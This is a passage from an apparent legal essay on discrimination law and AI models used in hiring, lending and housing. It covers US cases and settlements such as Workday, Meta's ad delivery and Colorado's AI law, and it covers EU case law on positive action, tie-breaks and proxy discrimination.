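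In the June ruling, Lin also rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination statute doesn't protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that it can, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. If higher courts agree, applicants anywhere could use California's rules against the many software companies based there, even where federal agencies no longer pursue such cases. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

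In 2026, Workday also failed to get an early appeal, which would have taken legal questions to a higher court before a final judgment. The rulings therefore still come from a single trial judge and don't bind other courts.

Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" race, age or disability. If true, this is a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, and it would satisfy someone who thinks withholding these traits from a system is enough, but it doesn't answer a claim of disparate impact. Workday also says it tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, which is more relevant to that claim. If the case continues, the plaintiffs can seek the test results as evidence.

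### A remedy inside Meta's advertising system

The settlement in *United States v. Meta* (2022) included a results-based remedy for a product already in use. The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced the settlement the same day, 21 June 2022. It alleged that Facebook had let advertisers use traits such as race and sex to choose who was eligible to see housing advertisements, and that Facebook's own software relied on such traits in deciding which eligible users saw them. The complaint claimed both disparate treatment and disparate impact, but no court ruled on either claim. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and gave up a tool that found new audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build a system to narrow the gaps in who saw housing advertisements.

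The second allegation concerned how Facebook chooses who sees an advertisement, a step that advertisers don't control. An advertiser defines an eligible audience, such as adults within a certain distance of Chicago. Each time one of them opens Facebook, an automated auction picks the advertisement to show, based partly on how likely that person is to respond. If women click on an advertisement for a flat more often than men, the software shows it mostly to women, even though the advertiser asked for both.

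Meta introduced its variance reduction system for housing ads in January 2023. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares the mix of sexes and estimated races among them with the mix in the eligible audience. It then adjusts the ad's value in later auctions, which makes the ad more or less likely to win, and repeats the measurement as the campaign runs. Meta said that the part of the system that makes these adjustments doesn't receive any individual's sex or estimated race.

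The gap between the audiences can be written as

gap = ½ × the sum over groups of |share of those eligible − share of views|.

Suppose an eligible audience is 60% white, 20% Black and 20% Hispanic, but the views are 72% white, 12% Black and 16% Hispanic. To match the eligible audience, 12% of the views would have to move from white people to Black people (8%) and Hispanic people (4%), so the gap is 12%. A gap of zero means every group gets the same number of views per eligible person, which is the advertising version of equal selection rates.

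Facebook doesn't ask users their race, so Meta estimated it with a standard method that combines surnames and postcodes with census data:

P(race | surname, postcode) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(postcode | race).

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and that Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain postcode. The odds that someone with that surname and postcode is Black are 1.5 × 3, or 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 82%. Meta summed such probabilities across many viewers and added random noise to the totals to protect privacy. The totals can be usable even if the estimates are wrong about many individuals.

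The parties agreed on targets for the end of 2023. The gap had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of covered housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. An outside firm, Guidehouse, was responsible for verifying Meta's compliance.

These figures measure access to housing less well than they seem to. Basileal Imana and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the settlement counts views rather than people. If ten women see an advertisement ten times each and 100 men see it once, the views are split equally, but ten times as many men have learned about the flat. The settlement also lets Meta close a gap by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group. The researchers tested the system by buying real advertisements and found that it reduced the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people.

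The system would correct a shortage of white viewers just as it corrects a shortage of Black viewers, so it enforces equality between groups regardless of which has been excluded from housing. But it relies on race estimates throughout its operation. Of the debiasing methods ranked earlier by legal risk, it most resembles a fairness constraint, whose legality is unsettled.

The settlement provided for court oversight only until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended the settlement, it no longer requires Meta to run the system.

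### A student lender in Massachusetts

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's refinancing model considered the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college, which it said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to test its models, set up a system of oversight and report to the attorney general, and no court ruled on the allegations.

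A lender that uses college default rates, like one that uses postcodes, judges borrowers partly by how other people from the same place repaid. This can make a reliable graduate of a college with many defaults look risky. The rate may still improve predictions, and Earnest could have argued at trial that this justified using it. The case settled, so it is unknown whether a court would have agreed.

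Massachusetts acted under its own consumer protection law as well as federal lending law, less than three months after President Trump ordered federal agencies to abandon disparate impact. Such state enforcement now matters more in lending because the Justice Department's lawyers concluded in 2026 that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover unequal effects.

### What Colorado's first law required

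The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) went further by imposing a general duty on companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and education. They had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which the bill defined as the use of AI that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" disfavouring people because of a protected characteristic. Companies using such systems also had to assess their effects every year. Developers who met certain requirements were presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state could still try to prove otherwise.

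The definition excluded AI that a company used solely to test for discrimination, or to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants to make it more diverse or to "redress historical discrimination". The law thus had both a duty concerned with results and an exemption for efforts to help excluded groups, and both are closer to anti-subordination than to anti-classification.

The law never took effect in this form. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations, and the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block it. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI argues mainly that the law violated free speech by forcing the company to change Grok's answers, but also that it was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado and violated equal protection. The equal protection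 argument centres on the exemption, which xAI alleges would protect a developer that built a model solely to increase diversity, while one that built a truthful model would risk liability for any disparate impact.

The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government a right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important, so the judge didn't have to find its arguments convincing to let it in.

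### Compelled discrimination and permitted discrimination

The Justice Department relied only on equal protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out the department's two claims, either of which a court could accept without the other. The department argued that the Colorado law's duty of care compelled companies to discriminate and that its exemption permitted them to.

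The claim of compulsion resembles the argument that the department's Office of Legal Counsel made against Title VII in June. The department argued that a company liable for disparities will adjust its model until they disappear, and that when jobs or college places are limited, this means taking them from other groups. It concluded that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance", in a passage quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

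The best answer is that the definition included the word "unlawful", so a disparity did not count as algorithmic discrimination unless some other law already prohibited it. Under Title VII, for example, an employer can defend a hiring model with unequal results by proving that it is job-related, so unequal results alone would not have made a justified model unlawful. Companies also had a duty of reasonable care, which they could meet by correcting biased records or dropping an input that predicted nothing. That duty can't sensibly have required separate cutoffs by race, since federal law forbids them.

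xAI's own complaint supports this answer. To show that the Colorado law was unnecessary, it points out that Title VII, other federal statutes and their Colorado equivalents "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same fields. If those laws are valid, a duty to take reasonable care not to break them is hard to describe as compelled discrimination.

The answer has two weaknesses. First, Colorado's duty applied to "reasonably foreseeable" risks, whereas *Ricci* requires a strong basis in evidence before an employer discards results because of race. A company worried about penalties of up to $20,000 per violation might have acted on weaker evidence and broken federal law. Colorado could reply that the company should have chosen a neutral fix. Second, and more seriously, the statute borrowed its meaning of "unlawful" from other discrimination laws and so depended on their validity. A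 Supreme Court ruling against disparate impact liability would therefore have undermined Colorado's duty too.

The claim about permitted discrimination has more support in the exemption's wording, which mentions diversity and historical discrimination. The Supreme Court has rejected both diversity and the general effects of past discrimination as reasons for racial preferences. States also can't always defend a law by arguing that it only leaves private people free to discriminate. In 1967 the Court struck down a California constitutional amendment that protected property owners' freedom to do so.

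Colorado's best reply is that the exemption covered expanding a pool, not choosing from it. Advertising a job more widely expands the pool, and a federal appeals court accepted that in 1997. The exemption also applied only to the new law. A company that rejected white applicants because of their race would still have broken Title VII and Colorado's older discrimination statute, a liability that the California amendment's beneficiaries did not face.

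This reply works for an applicant pool but less well for a customer pool. A bank expands its customer pool by approving loans, so it could have read the exemption as covering a preference in lending decisions. Colorado could have removed the doubt by limiting the exemption to outreach. A court could also have struck down the exemption and left the duty in place, which is one reason to consider the two claims separately.

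The Justice Department's 2026 position is hard to reconcile with its 2022 settlement with Meta. The settlement set numerical targets by estimated race and required a system that adjusted its decisions to reach them. That is much closer to the calibration the department now calls unconstitutional than Colorado's requirement that companies take reasonable care, which left the method to them. The federal government has since moved a long way towards anti-classification, but neither position is a court ruling.

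### The agreed stay and the second law

No judge has ruled on these arguments. On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge approved a pause that all sides had requested. xAI has asked for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues, and Colorado's attorney general may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also applies to any replacement law passed in the same session. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as protecting xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the state would not enforce the law at all during the pause.

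Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported stronger rules.

The new law mostly gives people information and a chance to object. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that a company must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. They can then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person review the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change it and may not simply defer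 to the software.

These rights could help an applicant whose file contains a mistake, but they don't help much when a model works as designed and still selects fewer people from one group. An individual rejection can look reasonable, and the applicant doesn't see the overall numbers. The new law does settle part of what *Mobley* leaves to the courts. In lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination statutes, it divides liability between the software's developer and the company using it according to fault. It also voids contract terms that would shift one party's liability for discrimination to the other.

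The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general proposed rules under it on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The stay gives xAI 28 days after the final rules are adopted to request its injunction. The order refers to the adoption of rules, and Cooper and colleagues read it that way, although Davis Wright Tremaine read the deadline as 11 June, four weeks after the law was signed. As of 16 November, the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on the merits.

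The court may never decide the equal protection claims because, as EPIC notes, the repeal may have made some or all of the case moot, leaving no live dispute to resolve. The claim of compelled discrimination looks especially vulnerable, since the duty xAI challenged is gone. xAI could amend its complaint to challenge the new notices, but that dispute would mainly be about speech and the burden on business. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that in July, two months after Polis signed the replacement law, a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still singled out the repealed one.

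## Which preferences for disadvantaged groups does EU law allow?

EU law lets member states authorise an employer to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, provided that someone first considers both candidates individually. It doesn't let an employer choose a clearly weaker candidate because of sex. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set these limits in five cases between 1995 and 2002, all about helping women at work. The Court allows more freedom at earlier stages, such as training and invitations to interview, and a screening model operates at one of those stages.

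### Permission without a duty

The main provision on sex is Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, equal treatment "shall not prevent" a member state from giving the under-represented sex "specific advantages" to make it easier to pursue a job, or to prevent or compensate for career disadvantages. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination in Article 21 and requires equality between women and men in all areas in Article 23. The second paragraph of Article 23 repeats the treaty's permission in shorter form, according to *Equality between women and men*, a page from the EU's rights agency, FRA.

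EU directives, which member states must write into national law, contain similar clauses. The 2006 sex equality directive refers back to the treaty. Article 5 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) covers race and ethnic origin, and Article 7 of *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation at work. Both allow measures to "prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to" the characteristic. Neither mentions under-representation, so a group might also qualify because of another disadvantage, such as lower pay.

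None of these clauses requires a firm to give anyone preference. Eurac Research's *The 23rd of all EU-r rights* says that the Charter likewise permits but doesn't require governments to adopt special measures.

It is less clear what a private employer may do on its own initiative, and national laws differ. Iordache's *Positive action (article 5 Directive 2000/43, article 7 Directive 2000/78)* explains that Romania's law expressly covers measures by private bodies. Luxembourg's Labour Code, as quoted in Hoffmann's report of the same title, permits positive action without specifying who may take it. If a country bans sex discrimination and its law has no exception for positive action, an employer there probably has no authority to prefer anyone. The employer could argue that national courts must interpret national law in line with the directives, but a clause that lets a state create an exception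 doesn't show that the state has created one. The five leading cases don't settle what private employers may do, because each concerned a public body acting under national law.

### From *Kalanke* to *Lommers*

In all five cases, a national court asked the Court of Justice what EU law meant and then had to apply the answer to the facts.

A law in the German state of Bremen gave women priority over equally qualified men for public posts wherever women held fewer than half the jobs in a pay bracket. Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glißmann applied to manage a section of the parks department. A conciliation board rated them equally qualified, so the law required the city to promote Glißmann. In *Kalanke v Bremen* (1995), the Court held that EU law didn't allow this automatic priority. The sex equality directive then in force permitted measures to promote equal opportunity, but the Court read that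 exception strictly because it limited an individual's right to equal treatment. It added that Bremen was pursuing equal representation at every level directly, instead of providing the equal opportunity that was supposed to produce it.

Women's rights campaigners promised to seek a change to the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *European Court Rejects Using Quotas to Hire and Promote Women*. The wording now in Article 157(4) took effect in May 1999.

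By then the Court had softened its position. North Rhine-Westphalia had a similar law, but with a saving clause that let a man be promoted instead if reasons specific to him outweighed the woman's priority. Hellmut Marschall, a teacher, challenged the law after the authorities told him they would promote an equally qualified woman. In *Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the Court accepted it on two conditions. Each equally qualified man must get an objective assessment that can override the woman's priority, and its criteria must not discriminate against women. Without the second condition, seniority or being the family's sole earner could have cancelled the priority in most cases.

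The Court also explained why a tie-break could promote equal opportunity. Employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women because of stereotypes, such as the expectation that women will interrupt their careers. Equal qualifications therefore don't give a man and a woman "the same chances". France and the United Kingdom had objected that the saving clause would rarely apply, so an ordinary male candidate would be no better off than Kalanke. They were right about men with no special circumstances, and the clause protects a man who has them only if someone looks for them.

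In *Badeck and Others* (2000), forty-six members of the state parliament of Hesse challenged a law that set binding two-year targets for women in public jobs. The targets varied by sector. A woman had priority only if her qualifications were indistinguishable from a man's and no "reasons of greater legal weight" favoured him. The Court accepted the law. Its test bans automatic and unconditional priority and requires an objective assessment of every candidate's personal situation.

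The Court also accepted three measures from Hesse. For some temporary academic posts, Hesse tied the target for women to their share of graduates in the subject, which resembles the comparison with qualified people that US courts require. Hesse also reserved at least half of certain training places for women. The Court noted that men could train in the private sector and could take any places that women left unfilled. Finally, Hesse guaranteed interviews to qualified women.

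In *Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000), the Court rejected a stronger preference. Sweden had created 30 professorships to increase the number of women, and universities had to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man unless the gap was so great that the appointment would not be objective. For a chair in hydrospheric science at Göteborg, the selection board ranked a woman first, Leif Anderson second and Elisabet Fogelqvist third. The first candidate withdrew, and the university appointed Fogelqvist. The Court found that the limit on the preference was too vague to apply precisely, so sex ultimately decided the outcome. It held that the rule was disproportionate "on any view" and that neither the new treaty wording nor restricting the rule to a few posts made it lawful. But the Court allowed a preference between candidates with "equivalent or substantially equivalent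 merits", again with an individual assessment.

The last case, *Lommers* (2002), concerned working conditions. The Dutch agriculture ministry employed 11,251 people, of whom 2,792 were women. It reserved its 128 subsidised nursery places for the women's children, except in emergencies. The Court accepted the scheme because places were scarce, women were more likely than men to leave their jobs for lack of childcare, and fathers could look for a nursery elsewhere. It required that fathers raising children alone have access on the same terms as women. The Court acknowledged that such a scheme might help to perpetuate the traditional division of roles. In 2010 it rejected a Spanish rule that gave employed mothers a right to leave on easier terms than employed fathers. The New Law Journal's *Alvarez v Sesa Start Espana ETT SA* (2010) summarises that ruling.

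### The interview list

The screening model chooses people for interview, so the closest precedent is the interview rule in *Badeck*. Where women were under-represented, Hesse had to interview either all the women who met the requirements for the post or at least as many women as men. If 200 men and 60 women met the requirements and there was time for 100 interviews, interviewing 50 of each would satisfy the rule. A qualified woman would then have an 83% chance of an interview and a qualified man a 25% chance, which is a much larger preference than any tie-break would give.

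The Court accepted Hesse's interview rule because an interview gives candidates an opportunity, not a job. However, its answer applies "where male and female candidates have equal qualifications", and the rule itself doesn't contain those words. If they mean that both candidates meet the requirements, the 50–50 list is lawful, but if they mean that the two are equally good, the rule is only another tie-break. The first reading fits the judgment better, because the Court described a preliminary check that candidates meet the conditions and didn't attach the requirement of individual assessment to this part of its answer. If national law supports it, an employer could therefore use a model to check which candidates meet the requirements and then invite equal numbers of women and men. The practice would be harder to defend if the model ranked everyone and the employer lowered the cutoff for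 women until the numbers matched.

The employer can also change what counts as a qualification. Hesse told its departments to credit skills gained by caring for relatives where they were relevant to the job, to disregard seniority unless it mattered for the work, and not to mark people down for part-time work or family leave. The Court of Justice noted that these criteria are neutral in wording but generally favour women, and that they aim at "substantive rather than formal" equality. Nobody in the case disputed their legitimacy, and the Court endorsed them a few months later in *Abrahamsson*. It accepted neutral criteria knowing whom they were meant to help, which the US Office of Legal Counsel does not do for race. Developers could follow Hesse's example by removing a penalty for career gaps. However, the Court required such criteria to be applied transparently and to be open to review,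 which is harder with a complex model than with a written checklist.

If group B is an ethnic group, the race directive applies instead, and the five cases are only a guide. The European Parliament's summary of a European Commission report on that directive similarly distinguishes positive action, such as special training and targeted information about vacancies, from "positive discrimination", meaning automatic and absolute preference.

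### When are two scores equal?

Human assessors often give two people the same grade, but a model that produces scores with several decimal places almost never does. An exact tie-break would therefore do nothing, and the employer has to decide how close is close enough. Let δ be the largest gap that it will ignore. A woman then wins whenever

woman's score ≥ man's score − δ, which is the same as woman's score + δ ≥ man's score.

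Applying a tie-break to everyone in this way is the same as giving every woman δ extra points. Suppose that near a cutoff of 70, ten men and ten women score in each one-point interval, and the number of interviews is fixed. If δ is 2, the women's cutoff falls to 69 and the men's rises to 71, so ten women replace ten men. Separate cutoffs are the method that US law most clearly treats as discrimination. EU law could still allow them if people two points apart have "substantially equivalent" merits and the preference isn't automatic.

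The Court has given no number for δ. Basing it on the model's error could treat two people as equal when one is probably better. Suppose each score has an independent standard error of 3 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of 3 × √2, or 4.2, and the usual 95% test would not find a significant difference unless the scores were more than 8 points apart. But with a gap of 8 points and no other information, there is about a 97% chance that the higher scorer really is better. Treating the two as equal would repeat the Swedish mistake. It would also reward bad engineering, because a less accurate model would justify a larger preference.

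A candidate who scores 2 points higher than another has about a 68% chance of being better, and one who scores 1 point higher has a 59% chance. An employer could reasonably treat such gaps as immaterial, particularly if it fixed δ in advance and could show that they make little difference to the work.

### Can software consider an individual?

EU law does not allow even a narrow tie-break that always favours women, so something must be able to override it. The Hesse law offers some support for automating the override. According to the state's government, the "reasons of greater legal weight" came from five groups of rules, which favoured people such as seriously disabled candidates, the long-term unemployed and former soldiers who had served at least twelve years. A program could check a candidate's file for all of these. The Court found that these rules made the women's priority conditional,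 but it left the national court to decide whether they ensured a proper individual assessment.

But a list covers only the circumstances that its drafters foresaw, while *Marschall* requires an assessment of "all criteria specific to the individual candidates". A model given only a CV lacks information on most of them. Michigan's automatic points had the same weakness, unlike the individual review in *Grutter*.

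The practical answer is to have people review the cases that the tie-break could change. In the example with δ at 2, only the 40 people with scores between 69 and 71 are affected, so the employer can read their files even if thousands applied. *Marschall* supports this, since its guarantee covers men who are as qualified as the women competing with them. Later judgments refer to the personal situations of "all the candidates", and a strict court might take that to mean every applicant. The reviewer also needs the authority and the information to choose the man, because the priority would still be automatic in practice if the reviewer approved every result.

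The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, supports the same conclusion. As adopted in 2016, it generally prohibits decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where an exception applies, such as explicit consent, the person can usually still ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the Court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An employer can't avoid the rule by having someone sign off a list that was in effect already settled by the model's output.

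### A tie-break for company boards

In 2022 the EU went beyond allowing tie-breaks and required some companies to use one. Directive 2022/2381 gave large listed companies until 30 June 2026 to have the under-represented sex hold at least 40% of non-executive director posts or 33% of all director posts. A company below the target must compare candidates using clear, neutrally worded criteria set in advance. If two candidates are equally qualified, it must choose the one from the under-represented sex, unless, in exceptional cases, reasons of greater legal weight favour the other.

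The wording closely follows *Marschall* and *Badeck*. The 40% is a target for the board as a whole, and it doesn't entitle a less qualified candidate to a seat. If a rejected candidate asks, companies must also disclose the criteria they used and how they compared the candidates. A company that ranked candidates with an opaque model would struggle to comply. Countries with equally effective measures could suspend these selection rules. The directive covers only directors, so it doesn't authorize employers to prefer anyone when they recruit other staff.

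### Accurate statistics and unisex insurance

A 2004 directive on goods and services required insurers to stop charging men and women different premiums, but it let member states keep differences based on accurate statistics, with no end date. Belgium used this option for life insurance, and the consumer group Test-Achats challenged it. The Council, which represents national governments, argued that men and women aren't in comparable situations if their risks differ.

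In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, decided in March 2011, the Court rejected this argument. It reasoned that the directive treated men and women as comparable by making equal premiums the rule. It held that an exception that could last indefinitely worked against the aim of equal premiums and was incompatible with Articles 21 and 23 of the Charter. The exception became invalid on 21 December 2012.

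This is a strong form of anti-classification. The Court didn't ask which sex was worse off, and the ruling also ended discounts for women, who on average cost car insurers less. An insurer can't defend a sex-based price by proving that its model is accurate. The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result for workplace pensions. But the judgment doesn't prohibit every use of sex in a model, because it depends partly on the directive's purpose and the Court accepted that lawmakers could introduce equal premiums gradually. Article 6 of the directive still allows measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to sex.

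### Does EU law oppose subordination?

Supporters of that description can also cite the Court's reasoning. *Marschall* rests on how employers treat women as a group, and in *Badeck* the Court explicitly preferred substantive to formal equality. In *CHEZ*, a 2015 case about electricity meters in a mainly Roma district, the Court also took account of the stigma a practice caused. Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued in 2021 that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, and that fairness metrics which preserve existing inequalities are therefore hard to reconcile with that aim.

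The structure of the law supports anti-classification. Waddington (2011) observes that the words "shall not prevent" make positive action look like a departure from equality instead of a part of it. The Court also treats positive action as an exception to an individual right and interprets it strictly. It allows a preference in final selection only between candidates of nearly equal merit, which helps few people if exclusion has already left a group with weaker qualifications. Group B's applicants went to worse schools, so most of those the screening model rejects would score more than two points below the cutoff.

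Substantive equality also isn't quite the same as anti-subordination. Article 157(4) and the boards directive protect whichever sex is under-represented, so they could support a preference for men in primary teaching without evidence that men have a lower social standing. A declaration attached to the 1999 treaty change says states "should" help women first, but doesn't require it. The race directive is closer to anti-subordination because it refers to disadvantage rather than numbers, though the Court's main decisions on positive action have concerned sex.

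## How does EU law treat a model that disadvantages a group?

Under EU law, a developer who gives nobody a preference can still be responsible for discrimination if a model puts a protected group at a disadvantage. There is almost no defence if a court classifies this as direct discrimination, but whoever uses the model can justify indirect discrimination as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A model that disadvantages a group through ordinary proxies probably discriminates indirectly, but the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination is uncertain, and none of the Court of Justice's leading cases on it concerns machine learning.

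### Sorting a disparity

A hiring model that receives applicants' sex and lowers women's scores treats them less favourably "on grounds of" sex, which is direct discrimination. The exceptions are narrow. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) gives the example of a women's clothing brand that hires only women to model its clothes. Accurate predictions do not justify direct discrimination. The EU Court of Justice ended sex-based insurance premiums even though sex helped predict risk.

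A Greek rule that police recruits must be at least 1.70 metres tall didn't mention sex, but it excluded far more women than men, so the Court of Justice treated it as indirect discrimination. A model that penalises career gaps can disadvantage women in the same way. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers can also discriminate directly without meaning to, because direct discrimination, unlike disparate treatment in the United States, requires no discriminatory intent.

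The claimant must produce enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination, which the defendant must then rebut. According to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022), claimants in Europe don't have to identify the specific rule that caused the disparity. That helps when a model has hundreds of inputs. The Court has also held that an employer's refusal to explain a hiring decision may be relevant evidence, but this helps only people who suspect that something is wrong.

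EU law protects fewer groups outside employment. For goods and services, EU directives prohibit discrimination only by ethnic origin and sex, so a lender whose model disadvantages disabled borrowers would have to check national law.

### The test from *Bilka-Kaufhaus*

Bilka, a German department store chain, gave part-time workers a company pension only if they had worked full-time for at least 15 years over a 20-year period. Karin Weber von Hartz had switched to part-time work and didn't qualify. Most part-time workers were women, so the rule raised a question of indirect sex discrimination. Bilka said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays.

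In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), the Court held that an employer can justify such a rule if it serves a real business need and is suitable and necessary for meeting that need. It left the German court to apply the test. The directives now contain a similar test, which requires a legitimate aim pursued by appropriate and necessary means.

The screening employer could easily name an aim, such as finding people who will do the job well. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) notes that saving money alone would probably not be enough. Necessity is harder to prove. If the employer could reasonably obtain an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, it should use that one. According to Kelly-Lyth, this arguably requires a reasonable effort to reduce bias. In the EU the employer has to prove necessity, whereas in a US disparate impact case the worker has to show that an alternative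 exists. An EU employer that never looked for another model therefore has little evidence to offer.

Some scholars expect courts to find most of these models justified. Philipp Hacker argues that a model which predicts well will usually be more effective than human judgment, so a court will find no equally good alternative. Kelly-Lyth replies with a hypothetical employer whose model favours people who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. High scorers are later promoted, but the managers who decide promotions favour men, so the model's accuracy partly reflects their bias.

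Kelly-Lyth wants courts to ask why each trait matters for the job, though she accepts that existing case law may not require this. The rule would be hard to meet for complex models, because their developers often can't explain why a trait matters. A narrower rule would follow more easily from *Bilka*. It would require the employer to show that the outcome the model predicts is a sound measure of performance, since predicting a biased measure doesn't meet a real business need.

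### Electricity meters and Danish housing

In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court considered a practice that applied to a whole neighbourhood. The Bulgarian electricity company CHEZ normally installed meters about 1.7 metres above the ground, but in one mainly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa it put them six or seven metres up on poles, where residents couldn't read them. The company said it wanted to stop tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and wasn't Roma, complained.

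The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. It told the Bulgarian court to consider that the company had made remarks linking tampering to Roma people and that the practice covered everyone in the district, whether or not they had tampered with anything. Nikolova could rely on the law because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. If the practice was only indirectly discriminatory, CHEZ had to show that no less restrictive measure would work and that the harm, including the stigma, was not excessive.

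A fraud model that raises the risk score of everyone in a district would have a similar effect. A court would look for a link between the model's design and residents' ethnicity, such as an email about "Roma areas", before calling it direct discrimination under *CHEZ*. Without such a link, the outcome would probably depend on whether the model's use could be justified.

The Court has been less willing to find discrimination based on a single fact that correlates with ethnicity. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender demanded extra identification from a Danish citizen born outside the EU. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, because a person's country of birth doesn't by itself establish an ethnic origin.

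The Court of Justice returned to the question on 18 December 2025. Danish law requires plans to reduce the share of public family housing in "transformation areas". These are districts with social problems where immigrants from "non-Western" countries and their descendants have made up more than half the residents for five years. Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen challenged the termination of their leases. Advocate General Ćapeta had advised the Court that the law discriminated directly, as IEU Monitoring's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-417/23* (2025) reports.

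The Court of Justice of the European Union left that decision to the Danish judges but gave them guidance, set out in its press release *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025). Ethnic origin depends on several factors, such as nationality, religion, language and background, and no single one is sufficient. A criterion that covers several ethnic groups can still be inseparable from ethnic origin, and a law's drafting documents can help prove this. A higher risk of losing one's home can count as less favourable treatment. If the discrimination is indirect, the disadvantage doesn't have to fall on only one ethnic group. Denmark would also have to explain why districts with the same social problems but fewer immigrants are exempt.

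The case then went back to Denmark's Eastern High Court, according to The Brussels Times' *Forced integration of migrants in Denmark can be discrimination, European court rules* (2025). The ruling gives claimants better arguments against AI systems than *Jyske Finans* did. A model that combines birthplace, language and surname uses several of the factors that together make up ethnic origin. A person whom a fraud model selects for investigation might also be able to complain of the increased risk of a penalty before receiving one.

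### When does a proxy discriminate directly?

In 1990, the Court of Justice held in *Dekker* that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, although many women aren't pregnant. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth build on such cases in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) to argue that scholars have concentrated too much on indirect discrimination and that some biased algorithms discriminate directly. A company whose model discriminated directly would be unable to defend it as accurate or useful.

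A later paper, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), turns the argument into two questions. The first is whether an input, or a combination of inputs, is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. The second is whether the model used it in a way that significantly influenced the result. Both questions matter because a model can be trained on photographs of faces, for example, which reveal skin colour, without necessarily using that information to disadvantage anyone.

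British courts, whose case law developed alongside the EU's, apply a strict version of the first test:

P(person belongs to the group | the criterion disadvantages that person) = 1.

The standard example is a swimming pool that gave free entry to people over the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Everyone aged 60 to 64 who had to pay was a man. It didn't matter that the rule didn't affect most men.

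Several inputs can pass this test together even if each would fail alone. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Neither having attended it nor being over 50 reveals a person's sex, but everyone who meets both conditions may be a man. A machine-learning model can find such combinations without its developers noticing. The five facts that identified a member of group B with 97% probability would still fail, because 3% of the people who match all five belong to group A.

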